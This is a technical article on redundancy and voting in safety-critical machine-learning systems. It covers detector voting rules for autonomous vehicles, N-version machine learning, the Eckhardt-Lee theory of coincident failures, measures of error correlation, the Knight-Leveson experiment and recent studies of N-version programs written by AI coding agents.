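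If a machine brakes when either of two detectors alarms, adding a third detector and requiring two of the three to alarm can't reduce the number of missed obstacles, because an obstacle that both original detectors miss can trigger at most one alarm. The change does reduce false alarms, in this example from 180 to 40. That is valuable if unnecessary braking is dangerous or the machine has to keep working after one channel fails.

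Which rule is more cautious depends on which action is dangerous. An unnecessary dose from an insulin pump can kill, so it may be safer to require both channels to agree before the pump gives one. Requiring both channels to agree before applying an emergency brake would be less safe than relying on a single detector.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, give an example in which this matters. Four of a car's five decision modules classify an object as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the majority decides to drive on. They present this as a success, because in their example the object is a bag. But if the fifth module has the only sensor that works well in the current light, the vote removes the one correct warning. For a possible person in the road, it would be safer to slow down on a single alarm and look again.

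Averaging uses the detectors' scores instead of their yes-or-no outputs. With scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the average is 0.57 and the car brakes, although two detectors gave no alarm. With 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.43 and the car doesn't brake, although two detectors gave an alarm. Averaging can therefore miss more or fewer obstacles than a majority vote, depending on the scores, and a confidently wrong detector can outweigh two correct ones.

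Combining numerical outputs, such as steering angles, requires other precautions. Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018), in *Model Fusion*, used a weighted average of the outputs of three steering networks. Averaging can be dangerous when there are two good answers. If one network steers 10° left around an obstacle and another steers 10° right, the average is straight ahead. The median, or middle value, protects against a single extreme answer. For angles of 2°, 3° and 40°, the median is 3°, while the average is 15°.

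Another option is to stop whenever the channels disagree. If two detectors can output only "obstacle" or "clear", and braking is the safe action, this is the same as braking when either detects an obstacle. The two rules differ when there are more than two possible outputs.

### Why different wrong answers are safer

Suppose a car passes a sign with a speed limit of 20, and three models read the sign. If two of them read it as 70, the majority is 70 and the system doesn't detect a problem. If they read it as 50, 70 and 120, all three are wrong, but there is no majority, so the system can fall back on a low speed.

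Models tend to confuse signs that look alike, so their wrong answers match more often than they would if chosen at random. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) give the example of reading a speed limit of 20 as 70, a frequent and dangerous mistake. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is less serious, since both signs warn the driver to take care.

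Gao and colleagues regard the lack of a majority as a drawback and suggest that the model with the best record could decide. This produces more answers but discards a warning that at least two models are wrong. Its value depends on whether the car can continue safely without an answer.

Their preferred method multiplies each model's probabilities by a weight, then adds them up for each sign. They calculate the risk of each type of error as its probability times its severity, and give more weight to models with lower risk. This reflects safety better than weighting by accuracy does. However, a model's weight is the same for all its answers, regardless of how dangerous each would be if wrong. If the combined score is 0.55 for a speed limit of 70 and 0.45 for a limit of 20, the system still reports 70, although 20 would be the safer choice.

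### Matching boxes before voting

An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, so a voter must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Nagao and Machida group boxes with the same label and a value of at least 0.5. They then compare three rules, which keep a group if any, at least half, or all of the detectors found it.

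In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues require two boxes to have an intersection over union above 0.8 to count as the same object. Such strict matching is a problem for distant objects. If two detectors draw boxes 20 pixels wide around a pedestrian, and one box is 3 pixels to the side of the other, the boxes share 17 of the 23 pixel columns they cover. That gives a value of 0.74, so the voter treats them as different objects. Under a majority rule, it could drop the pedestrian even though two detectors found her. A looser threshold, however, may merge two people standing close together.

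With three detectors, the first detector's box may match the second's, and the second's may match the third's, while the first and third do not match. The designers have to decide whether the three boxes count as one object or two.

Boxes from different cameras also need a common coordinate system. For parallel cameras mounted 60 cm apart, the unadjusted boxes around a pedestrian 50 cm wide would not overlap at any distance, because the shift between the images always exceeds the pedestrian's width. Nagao and Machida scored one detector against the objects visible from a central camera. It scored 0.52 on the central camera's image but 0.21 on an image taken 60 cm to the left, and they attribute the drop to objects being displaced or hidden. Adjusting the boxes requires estimating the distance to each object, and that estimate can also be wrong.

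Differences between wrong answers also can't protect against missed objects. Two detectors that misread a sign may give different labels, but two that miss a pedestrian both return nothing. If every detector misses an object, no voting rule can recover it.

### N-version machine learning

Machida's group, the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, treats the models as black boxes and varies both the models and their inputs. *N-version Machine Learning System* gives the example of a car with two cameras that has to recognise a traffic light. Engineers can give one image to two different models, two images to copies of one model, or a separate image to each of two different models.

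Machida compares these with an example in which each model is wrong on 20% of inputs and the system fails only if both answers are wrong. Suppose that each model is wrong on half of the inputs that the other gets wrong, and that a model that is wrong on one camera's image has a 40% chance of being wrong on the other camera's image.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one image | | 20% |
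| Two models, one image | 0.5 × 20% | 10% |
| One model, two images | 0.4 × 20% | 8% |
| Two models, two images | (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125) × 20% | 5.5% |
| Independent failures | 20% × 20% | 4% |

For two models with two images, the calculation starts with the 20% of cases in which the first model is wrong on the first image. In 40% of these cases, the first model would also be wrong on the second image, and the second model then has a 50% chance of being wrong on it. In the other 60%, the first model would be right on the second image. The first model is right on 80% of all inputs, and these include the 10% of all inputs that only the second model gets wrong, so the second model's chance of error in this case is 10/80, or 0.125.

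Under this formula, the last arrangement is best for two equally accurate models whenever errors tend to coincide across both models and images. If the two models never failed on the same image, giving them the same image would be better. Using two images would bring back a 3% failure rate, because both models could then fail at once, each on its own image.

The formula also assumes that the cameras share no problem that affects the second model separately. Fog breaks this assumption because, if it causes the first model to fail on both images, the second is more likely to fail than its usual 50% overlap implies.

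The designs extend to three models that vote by majority, using either one image or three. Engineers can also create extra inputs from a single camera by adding noise to its image or rotating it slightly. This can correct mistakes that depend on small pixel details, but it can't add information missing from the original image.

Machida (2025) considers a two-model system that gives an answer only when the models agree, and defines its reliability as the probability that it doesn't output an error. By this definition, a system whose models always disagreed would be perfectly reliable, so a safety case also has to include how often the system gives no answer.

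How the system responds when voting produces no answer also matters. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Wen and colleagues built a simulated car that kept its current speed and steering when the models disagreed and the voter output nothing. With two models, one of them deliberately damaged, this tended to end in a collision with the vehicle in front. The car could instead have been designed to brake gently when the models disagreed, though that would have carried different risks.

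### Restoring models to a clean state

A model that was sound when deployed can change if radiation flips bits in memory or an attacker alters its weights. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues add *rejuvenation*, a mechanism that periodically reloads models from a protected copy.

The design distinguishes healthy models, compromised models that still give answers, and models that have stopped. A stopped model is easy to detect, so the system reloads it at once. A compromised one may look normal, so the system also reloads a randomly chosen running model at regular intervals. In the calculations, it does this every 300 seconds, and each reload makes the model unavailable for half a second.

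The voting rule depends on how many models are working. With three, two must agree, and with two, both must agree or the system skips the output. With one, the system accepts that model's answer unchecked, so it needs a time limit or a fallback. In the researchers' calculations, two models were more reliable than three because a skipped output did not count as an error. They warn that this advantage disappears where skipping is unsafe.

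Reloading removes damage that occurred after installation, but not mistakes learned in training, because the protected copy contains them too. If both models were trained without images of fog, reloading them every second would not help. The mechanism could instead load a model with a different architecture. This would add diversity over time, but engineers would then have to assess every combination that might run together.

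### Cost, delay and the voter

Machida (2025) describes N-version machine learning as cheap compared with N-version programming. That is fair for development if the models already exist or only need retraining, but not for separate sensors or separately collected and labelled data, which are the kinds of diversity that remove the most causes of shared failure.

The extra computation needed to run several models is harder to avoid. Three models of equal size need about three times as much as one. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues) describes duplication and design diversity as difficult to use in automated vehicles, partly for this reason. If computing power is fixed, each model has to be smaller or process fewer images per second, so the gain from voting has to outweigh the loss in each model's performance.

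If a model takes 40 milliseconds per image, running three in turn on one processor takes 120 milliseconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels another 1.6 m in the extra 80. Running them in parallel avoids most of this delay, but the voter still has to wait for the slowest. deVadoss and Artzt describe *lock-step* operation, in which all the modules process one image and wait for a decision before starting the next. The voter then needs a deadline and a rule for late answers. For an emergency brake, treating a missing answer as an alarm may be safer than ignoring it.

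The voter is also a single point of failure. If the channels fail together on one demand in 10 million but the voter fails on one in 100,000, the whole system fails about once in 100,000 demands. Wen and colleagues assume in both of their designs that the voter never fails, arguing that it is simple enough to verify formally or build in hardware. That is plausible for a voter that compares three labels, but one that matches bounding boxes from several cameras is a substantial program with its own design faults.

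Alternatively, the modules can exchange answers and reach a decision among themselves, as deVadoss and Artzt propose. Their method comes from *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a branch of computer science concerned with components that may fail in any way, including by sending different answers to different recipients. It needs at least 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so tolerating one takes four modules, whereas three would be enough with a trusted voter. The extra module and messages add cost and delay, and the guarantee holds only if at most *f* modules are faulty at once. If fog or a labelling mistake makes three of the four give the same wrong answer, the modules will agree on that answer.

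In some machines, engineers can avoid a central voter by connecting each channel to its own actuator. For example, they can wire each of two shutdown channels to cut the power that holds up a reactor's control rods, so that either channel can shut the reactor down alone. This works because dropping the rods is always the safe action. Steering has no action that is always safe, so a car with two steering channels still needs something to choose between them.

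## Measuring how often different models fail together

The benefit of any voting rule depends on how many failures the channels share. The earlier example of three obstacle detectors assumed that any two shared 20 of their 100 misses. For real models, engineers have to measure this overlap.

### Why separately developed versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. They imagined all the programs that different teams might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. For flight-control software, for example, a landing in severe wind shear is harder to handle correctly than level flight in perfect weather (Littlewood, 1996, *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*).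 For an ML component, the equivalent of these programs is all the models that one training procedure could produce, for instance from different random starting weights.

Suppose that two teams work separately, so that their programs are two independent random picks from this population. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In operation, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probabilities have to be averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for this average and Var for the variance, then

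P(one fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance adds to it unless all inputs are equally difficult, so even perfectly separate development usually won't make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose a model fails with probability 0.0001 on the 99% of inputs that are easy and 0.0901 on the 1% that are hard.

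| Inputs | Share of all inputs | One model fails, per million | Both fail, per million | Product of the two rates, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 1% | 90,100 | 8,118 | 8,118 |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 81 | 1 |

A system that fails only if both models fail does so about one-twelfth as often as one model, but 81 times as often as it would if the models failed independently. When one model fails, there is a 90% chance that the input was hard, so the other model's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 8.1%.

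The table also shows how an engineer could wrongly conclude that the models are independent. The product is correct for the easy inputs alone and for the hard inputs alone, but wrong for the mixture of the two, which is what the system receives in use.

### Majority voting

With three models and a majority vote, the system fails if at least two models fail. This treats any two wrong answers as a system failure, even if they differ and the voter could detect the conflict. Eckhardt and Lee made the same cautious choice, because a flight-control system may have nothing safe to fall back on. For an input of difficulty θ, the probability is

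3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³

The next table averages this over four different patterns of difficulty. In all of them, a single model fails 1,000 times in a million.

| Pattern of difficulty | Two models, both fail | Three models, at least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% of inputs at 0.0901, the rest at 0.0001 | 81 | 229 |
| 0.125% of inputs at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 800 | 1,120 |
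| 0.1% of inputs at 1, the rest at 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the third row, voting makes the system worse than a single model. If most models get an input wrong, a majority is more likely to be wrong than one model chosen at random. Eckhardt and Lee proved that majority voting is no worse on average than a single model if no input has difficulty above one half. They thought higher difficulties were probably rare in software. They are easier to imagine in machine learning, where a labelling mistake or a lack of foggy scenes in the training data could make nearly every model fail on the same images.

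Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if they failed independently, even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with the hardest inputs causing only one program in ten to fail. A majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if failures were independent, but it needs 17 with this pattern of difficulty.

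### When two methods find different inputs hard

If developers use forced diversity, the two versions come from different populations, and an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

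The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are also hard for method B, though not necessarily the same 1% as for method A, and that the failure probabilities are the same as before.

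| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail, per million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0% | 0.19 |

If the overlap is 1%, as chance alone would produce, the pair fails together as often as independent models would. With no overlap, it fails together about a fifth as often. This could happen if low sun were the only serious problem for a camera-based detector, heavy spray were the only one for a lidar-based detector, and the two conditions never occurred together. If a small, distant pedestrian is hard for both to detect, the covariance may well be positive despite the different sensors.

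Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A weaker result needs no such assumption. Since the square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

A pair with one version from method A and one from method B fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the all-A and all-B pairs would fail together equally often, mixing the methods cannot increase joint failures on average.

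If the methods are not equally good, an engineer who looks only at the correlation between failures can choose the worse pair of models. Suppose that method B produces models with a one in ten chance of failing on any input. Their failures are independent of A's, but an A model and a B model still fail together 100 times in a million, compared with 81 for two A models.

Littlewood and colleagues add that mixing methods does not always help with majority voting. They report that for some patterns of difficulty, three equally reliable versions made with different methods do worse in a two-out-of-three system than three made with one method.

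### From averages to a finished pair

These formulas give averages over all the versions that a method could produce, so a particular pair may be much better or worse. Engineers can rarely estimate the difficulty of each input for conventional software, because they would need many separately written programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats Eckhardt and Lee's model as essentially conceptual.

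If a model takes little compute to train, machine-learning developers can train it 100 times from different starting weights and record how many of the 100 fail on each test input. If 60 or 90 fail on an input, adding more models trained the same way will not fix the problem. These estimates apply only to that method and its training data, so developers would need new ones after changing the data or sensors.

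For the pair that will go into service, developers need a direct count of joint failures. Suppose that models A and B process the same million inputs, with the results that the difficulty example would lead one to expect:

| | B fails | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 81 | 919 |
| A is right | 919 | 998,081 |

Researchers summarise such counts in several ways. In the next table, *a* is the number of inputs on which both models fail, *b* and *c* are the numbers on which only one fails, and *d* is the number on which neither fails.

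| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | *a* divided by all inputs | 81 per million |
| Ratio to independence | Joint failure rate divided by the product of the two failure rates | 81 |
| Shared fraction | Share of one model's failures that the other has too | 8.1% |
| Disagreement | (*b* + *c*) divided by all inputs | 0.18% |
| Error correlation | (*ad* − *bc*)/√[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] | 0.08 |
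| Error consistency | (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) | 0.08 |
| Q-statistic | (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*) | 0.98 |

*Error consistency* measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies imply, where agreeing means both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 99.9% of the time would agree on 99.8002% of inputs by chance. Here they agree on 99.8162%, which is 8% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Because these models are equally accurate, their error consistency equals their error correlation.

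The same results thus give a correlation of 0.08, which looks negligible, and a Q-statistic of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, follow the usual convention that a correlation above 0.7 is strong. That convention is misleading for rare failures. If two models each fail with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability

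*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each fail with probability *p* = 10⁻⁴ and their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the probability that both fail together is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently. When *p* is small, the correlation almost equals the fraction of one model's failures that the other shares, so here the second model also fails in about 1% of the cases where the first does.

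Hardware engineers use a similar quantity, the *β-factor*, the probability that when one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. Littlewood cites earlier work that claimed to have data supporting values between 0.07 and 0.4.

For numerical predictions, Li and colleagues correlate the models' signed errors. If two models predict stopping distances, this correlation may mostly reflect ordinary errors of a few metres and reveal little about the rare predictions that are 100 m short. It is better to define a dangerous error first, such as a prediction more than 50 m short, and count how often both models make one on the same input. For classification, Li and colleagues use φ_K, a correlation coefficient that also works for categories. It runs from 0 to 1, so it does not show whether failures coincide more often or less often than they would by chance.

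### Why the ratios do not carry over

In the example, the two models fail together about one-twelfth as often as one model fails alone, and 81 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but engineers can't assume that either ratio will hold for another pair. Suppose that better training cuts each model's failure rate from 1,000 to 100 per million. If every input becomes ten times less likely to make either model fail, joint failures fall a hundredfold, to 0.8 per million. The pair is then over 120 times better than one model, but its joint failure rate is still 81 times what independence would predict. If instead hard inputs become ten times rarer but stay just as hard, joint failures fall only tenfold, to 8 per million. The pair is still 12 times better than one model, but its joint failure rate is now about 810 times what independence would predict.

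Popov and colleagues make the same point with data from a well-known 1980s experiment, which people could read as "30 times worse than independence" or "64 times better" than a single version. They warn that no theory justifies using either ratio to predict the results of another project.

### Expected overlap and redundancy effectiveness

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses two further measures. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the expected number of shared failures under independence is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. The score *Z* is the observed number of shared failures minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. In the example, one shared failure is expected and 81 occur, so *Z* is about 80.

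*Z* measures how strong the evidence against independence is, not how harmful the overlap is. With the same failure rates but only 100,000 inputs, it would be about 25. With a small test set, it can be close to zero even if two models share a dangerous number of failures.

The other measure, *redundancy effectiveness*, is the share of the possible gain that voting achieves:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version)/(reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one version)

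In the study, a program counts as reliable on a programming problem only if it passes every test for that problem. The researchers add up the gains over many groups of programs before dividing, because the fraction is undefined for a group with no possible gain.

The measure can also be calculated per input. In the majority example, voting reduces failures from 1,000 to 229 per million, and under independence it would reduce them to 3. The effectiveness is therefore 771/997, or about 77%, even though the system fails 76 times as often as it would under independence. Because the independent figure is so small, effectiveness is roughly the share of a single model's failures that voting removes. A system with 30 failures per million would score 97% and still fail ten times as often as under independence. For a safety decision, the system's failure rate of 229 per million is the figure to compare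 with the target.

### Measures for object detection

Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* defines two measures for classifiers. *Coverage of errors* is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all models get right. In the two-model example, coverage is 99.992% and certainty is 99.808%.

These are too crude for object detection, because one image can contain many objects. Nagao and Machida give the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole image right, so the original coverage and certainty are both zero. Counting by object gives a coverage of 2/3 and a certainty of 1/3. Their new measures average such fractions over all images:

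Cov_OD = 1 − average of (objects that every detector gets wrong/all objects)

Cer_OD = 1 − average of (objects that at least one detector gets wrong/all objects)

"All objects" includes false detections as well as real objects. Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability achievable with any voting rule lies between Cer_OD and Cov_OD, so engineers can compare combinations of detectors before choosing a rule. They consider a high Cov_OD with a sufficiently low Cer_OD ideal because it suggests the detectors make different errors.

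That advice needs care, because a detector can improve both figures by producing more false alarms. Suppose an image contains four objects and both detectors miss the same one. Cov_OD and Cer_OD are both 0.75. If one detector also reports four objects that do not exist, the total number of objects counted rises to eight, Cov_OD rises to 0.875 and Cer_OD falls to 0.375, although both detectors still miss the same object.

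Both measures also give a parked car 80 m away the same weight as a pedestrian directly ahead. If two detectors process 100 images with 20 objects each, and their only shared error is missing one pedestrian, Cov_OD is 0.9995. Images with no objects and no false detections count as perfect, so adding 900 of them would raise Cov_OD to 0.99995. A safety assessment needs a separate count of the objects that the vehicle could hit.

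### A procedure for measuring joint failures

All the models must process the same test inputs, drawn from the operational design domain in realistic proportions. If they use different sensors, the recordings must come from the same moments. For each input, engineers record which models failed dangerously and what each wrong answer was, because a voter can detect errors only when the models' answers conflict. They can then apply the actual voting rule, count system failures, and check whether voting beats the best single model. Machida found that with three models it does not always do so. Voting wins only if the other two models correct the best model's errors more often than they outvote it when it is right.

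The test inputs must be new to the developers as well as to the models. Ten models form 45 pairs. Suppose every pair has a true joint failure rate of 80 per million, and the developers test each pair on the same 100,000 inputs. They should expect eight joint failures per pair, but the pair with the fewest will probably show only two or three by chance. If they choose that pair, they need fresh inputs to measure its joint failure rate.

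Engineers should break results down by condition, such as weather, light, distance and type of object. They can then see where shared failures concentrate and recalculate the total for a different mix of conditions. For example, if hard inputs rose from 1% to 5% in winter, one model would fail about 4,600 times per million inputs and both would fail about 406 times. The study of generated code similarly separates ordinary tests from edge cases, so that a few difficult tests do not dominate its results.

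Joint failures are rare, so every count needs a confidence interval. The table gives 95% intervals for tests with about as many joint failures as the difficulty example predicts. The intervals assume each count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare, independent events.

| Test inputs | Joint failures seen | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 to 557 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 35 to 158 |
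| 1,000,000 | 81 | 64 to 101 |

With 10,000 inputs, there is a 44% chance of seeing no joint failure. The 3/*n* bound then limits the joint failure rate only to 300 per million, even though each model may have failed about ten times with no overlap. To show directly that the pair achieves 1 per million, the rate expected if their failures were independent, engineers would need 3 million inputs without a joint failure.

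Testers who know which conditions are hard can test those more heavily. In 100,000 hard inputs, they should see about 812 joint failures, so hard inputs contribute between about 76 and 87 joint failures per million to the overall rate. If they also test 100,000 easy inputs and see no joint failures, easy inputs could still contribute up to 30 per million. The overall rate is then at most about 117 per million, and finding this takes a fifth as many inputs as the million-input test. The calculation depends on knowing how common the hard conditions are, and it cannot reveal a hard condition that nobody thought to separate.

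Consecutive video frames are not independent. If both detectors miss the same cyclist in 30 consecutive frames, engineers should count that as one event, or calculate confidence intervals from the variation between separate drives.

Developers have to repeat the measurement after each update, as with any test record, even if only one model has changed. Retraining can make models more alike. For example, developers sometimes save labelling effort by letting an existing model label new recordings. If they retrain model B on model A's labels, B may learn to miss the pedestrians that A misses, including some that B used to detect. If A also labelled the test recordings, the pedestrians it missed would be absent from those labels, and the test would count both models as correct.

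## What experiments show about diversity and failure rates

Most of the large experiments on joint failures used conventional programs. Running a small program on a million inputs takes little computing time, and a reference program can supply the right answers. For trained models, people usually have to label the test inputs, so the experiments are smaller and seldom reveal the rare failures that matter most for safety.

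### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment, in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students all had the same written requirements and 15 worked examples, and they were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

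Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

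Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and all were right on more than 99%. Later accounts don't always match these counts. For instance, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* says that 24 of the programs failed at least once, but by the original figures only 21 did.

Even so, the programs often failed together, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were very similar, as one would expect if some inputs are hard for everyone.

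On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Three programs with a majority vote failed on about 40, so voting removed about 94% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the three with a vote would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs in a million, which is three times the square of the average failure probability. Voting therefore helped a great deal, even though a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least 27.

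### The dispute over method

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years before Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and his former students. They blamed the shared failures on casual classroom programming and too little testing.

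According to the reply, the students' programs were better than those in the critics' own published experiments. In one of these experiments, 18 programs failed on 27% of inputs individually and on 20% with three-way voting, although the 100 inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 tests, which only screened programs for the experiment.

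More testing might not have removed the shared faults anyway. In a study of eight other programs, cited in the reply, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. One of the critics' experiments suggests the same. Its six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of these was identical, but the 11 faults found afterwards included another identical pair. Two pairs are too few to prove much, but the pattern is plausible because testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

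Counting only identical faults understates how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson found that many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

Critics also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system fails only if the wrong answers match, since otherwise the voter can detect the conflict. Knight and Leveson replied that any program would be perfectly reliable by that standard if it aborted every time. The right definition depends on whether the machine has a safe fallback. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long, because backup procedures still allowed a safe landing. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed.

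A group led by NASA showed that the result could be repeated. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes its experiment, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification. The group included one of the critics and used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. It ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. A single program failed on about 6,000 inputs in a million, while three programs combined by a vote failed on about 200.

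### Whether dependent versions still help

Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that several versions can be worthwhile even if they do not fail independently. He thought a developer who can afford several is likely to get a more reliable system that way than by spending the money on one.

Hatton assumes that if voting makes mediocre programs 20 times more reliable, it will improve good programs by a larger factor, though not by as much as it would if the programs failed independently. The argument relies on this assumption because safety engineers' programs should be much better than a student's.

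Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, studied thousands of programs submitted to an online programming judge for three problems. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently, but as the programs got more reliable, the pairs departed further from independence. A likely reason is that unreliable programs contain many different careless mistakes, and once people have removed those, the remaining mistakes are more often ones that many programmers make.

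The two large experiments from the 1980s fit this pattern. The NASA-led group's programs failed nearly nine times as often as Knight and Leveson's, but gained more from voting (a factor of 30, compared with about 18). This comparison is weak because the programs solved different problems.

### Programs written by AI agents

Cost kept most developers from using several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions cost about *N* times as much as one, and that language models have now made programs far cheaper to write. The lower cost has also made large experiments easier.

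*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The researchers used the original specification, five agent systems and 23 language models, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

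At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three using a majority vote. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Discarding the worst program achieves most of the improvement that voting does, although the paper treats the fall from 387 to 131 with voting as strong evidence for N-version programming. The worst program alone accounts for 56% of all the single-program failures, and the average for the other 47 is 173.

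The published counts also suggest that a single shared fault caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three containing at least two of those programs would fail 419 times. There are 5,406 such groups, or 31% of the total, so the average across all groups would be about 131 failures. This matches the average the researchers found, and their worst group failed exactly 419 times. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, so voting would reduce the chance of failing on these inputs only from 37.5% to 31%.

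The researchers traced most of the shared failures to a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much bigger. For example, if two points are 2 cm apart and the third is midway between them but 1 mm off the line, the smallest circle has a radius of 1 cm, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5 cm. A program that makes this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2 cm.

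Using different programming languages or agent systems did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different agent systems, the figure was 87 out of 158.

Because students and agents worked from the same specification, their results are easier to compare with each other than with the NASA-led group's.

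| Failures per million inputs | One version | Three versions, majority vote | Most that independence would allow for three | Reduction from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-led group, 20 versions | 6,000 | 200 | 108 | 30 times |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 700 | 40 | 1.5 | 18 times |
| Coding agents, 48 versions | 387 | 131 | 0.4 | 3 times |

The most reliable programs gained the least from voting, and their failures were the furthest from independent. Three experiments cannot establish a general rule, but Hatton's argument depends on the opposite pattern.

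*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more tasks. Twelve language models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and combined the rest in groups of three and five.

Average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. This was 43% to 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved 27% or less of that gain. Mixing languages helped slightly, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

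No combination beat the best single model. The best pair reached 0.97, while one of its two models reached 0.98 alone. Using only that model would have made the system more reliable and cost less.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored where things were on it. Programs that share such a fault may fail on different tests in a test set but still fail on the same input in service.

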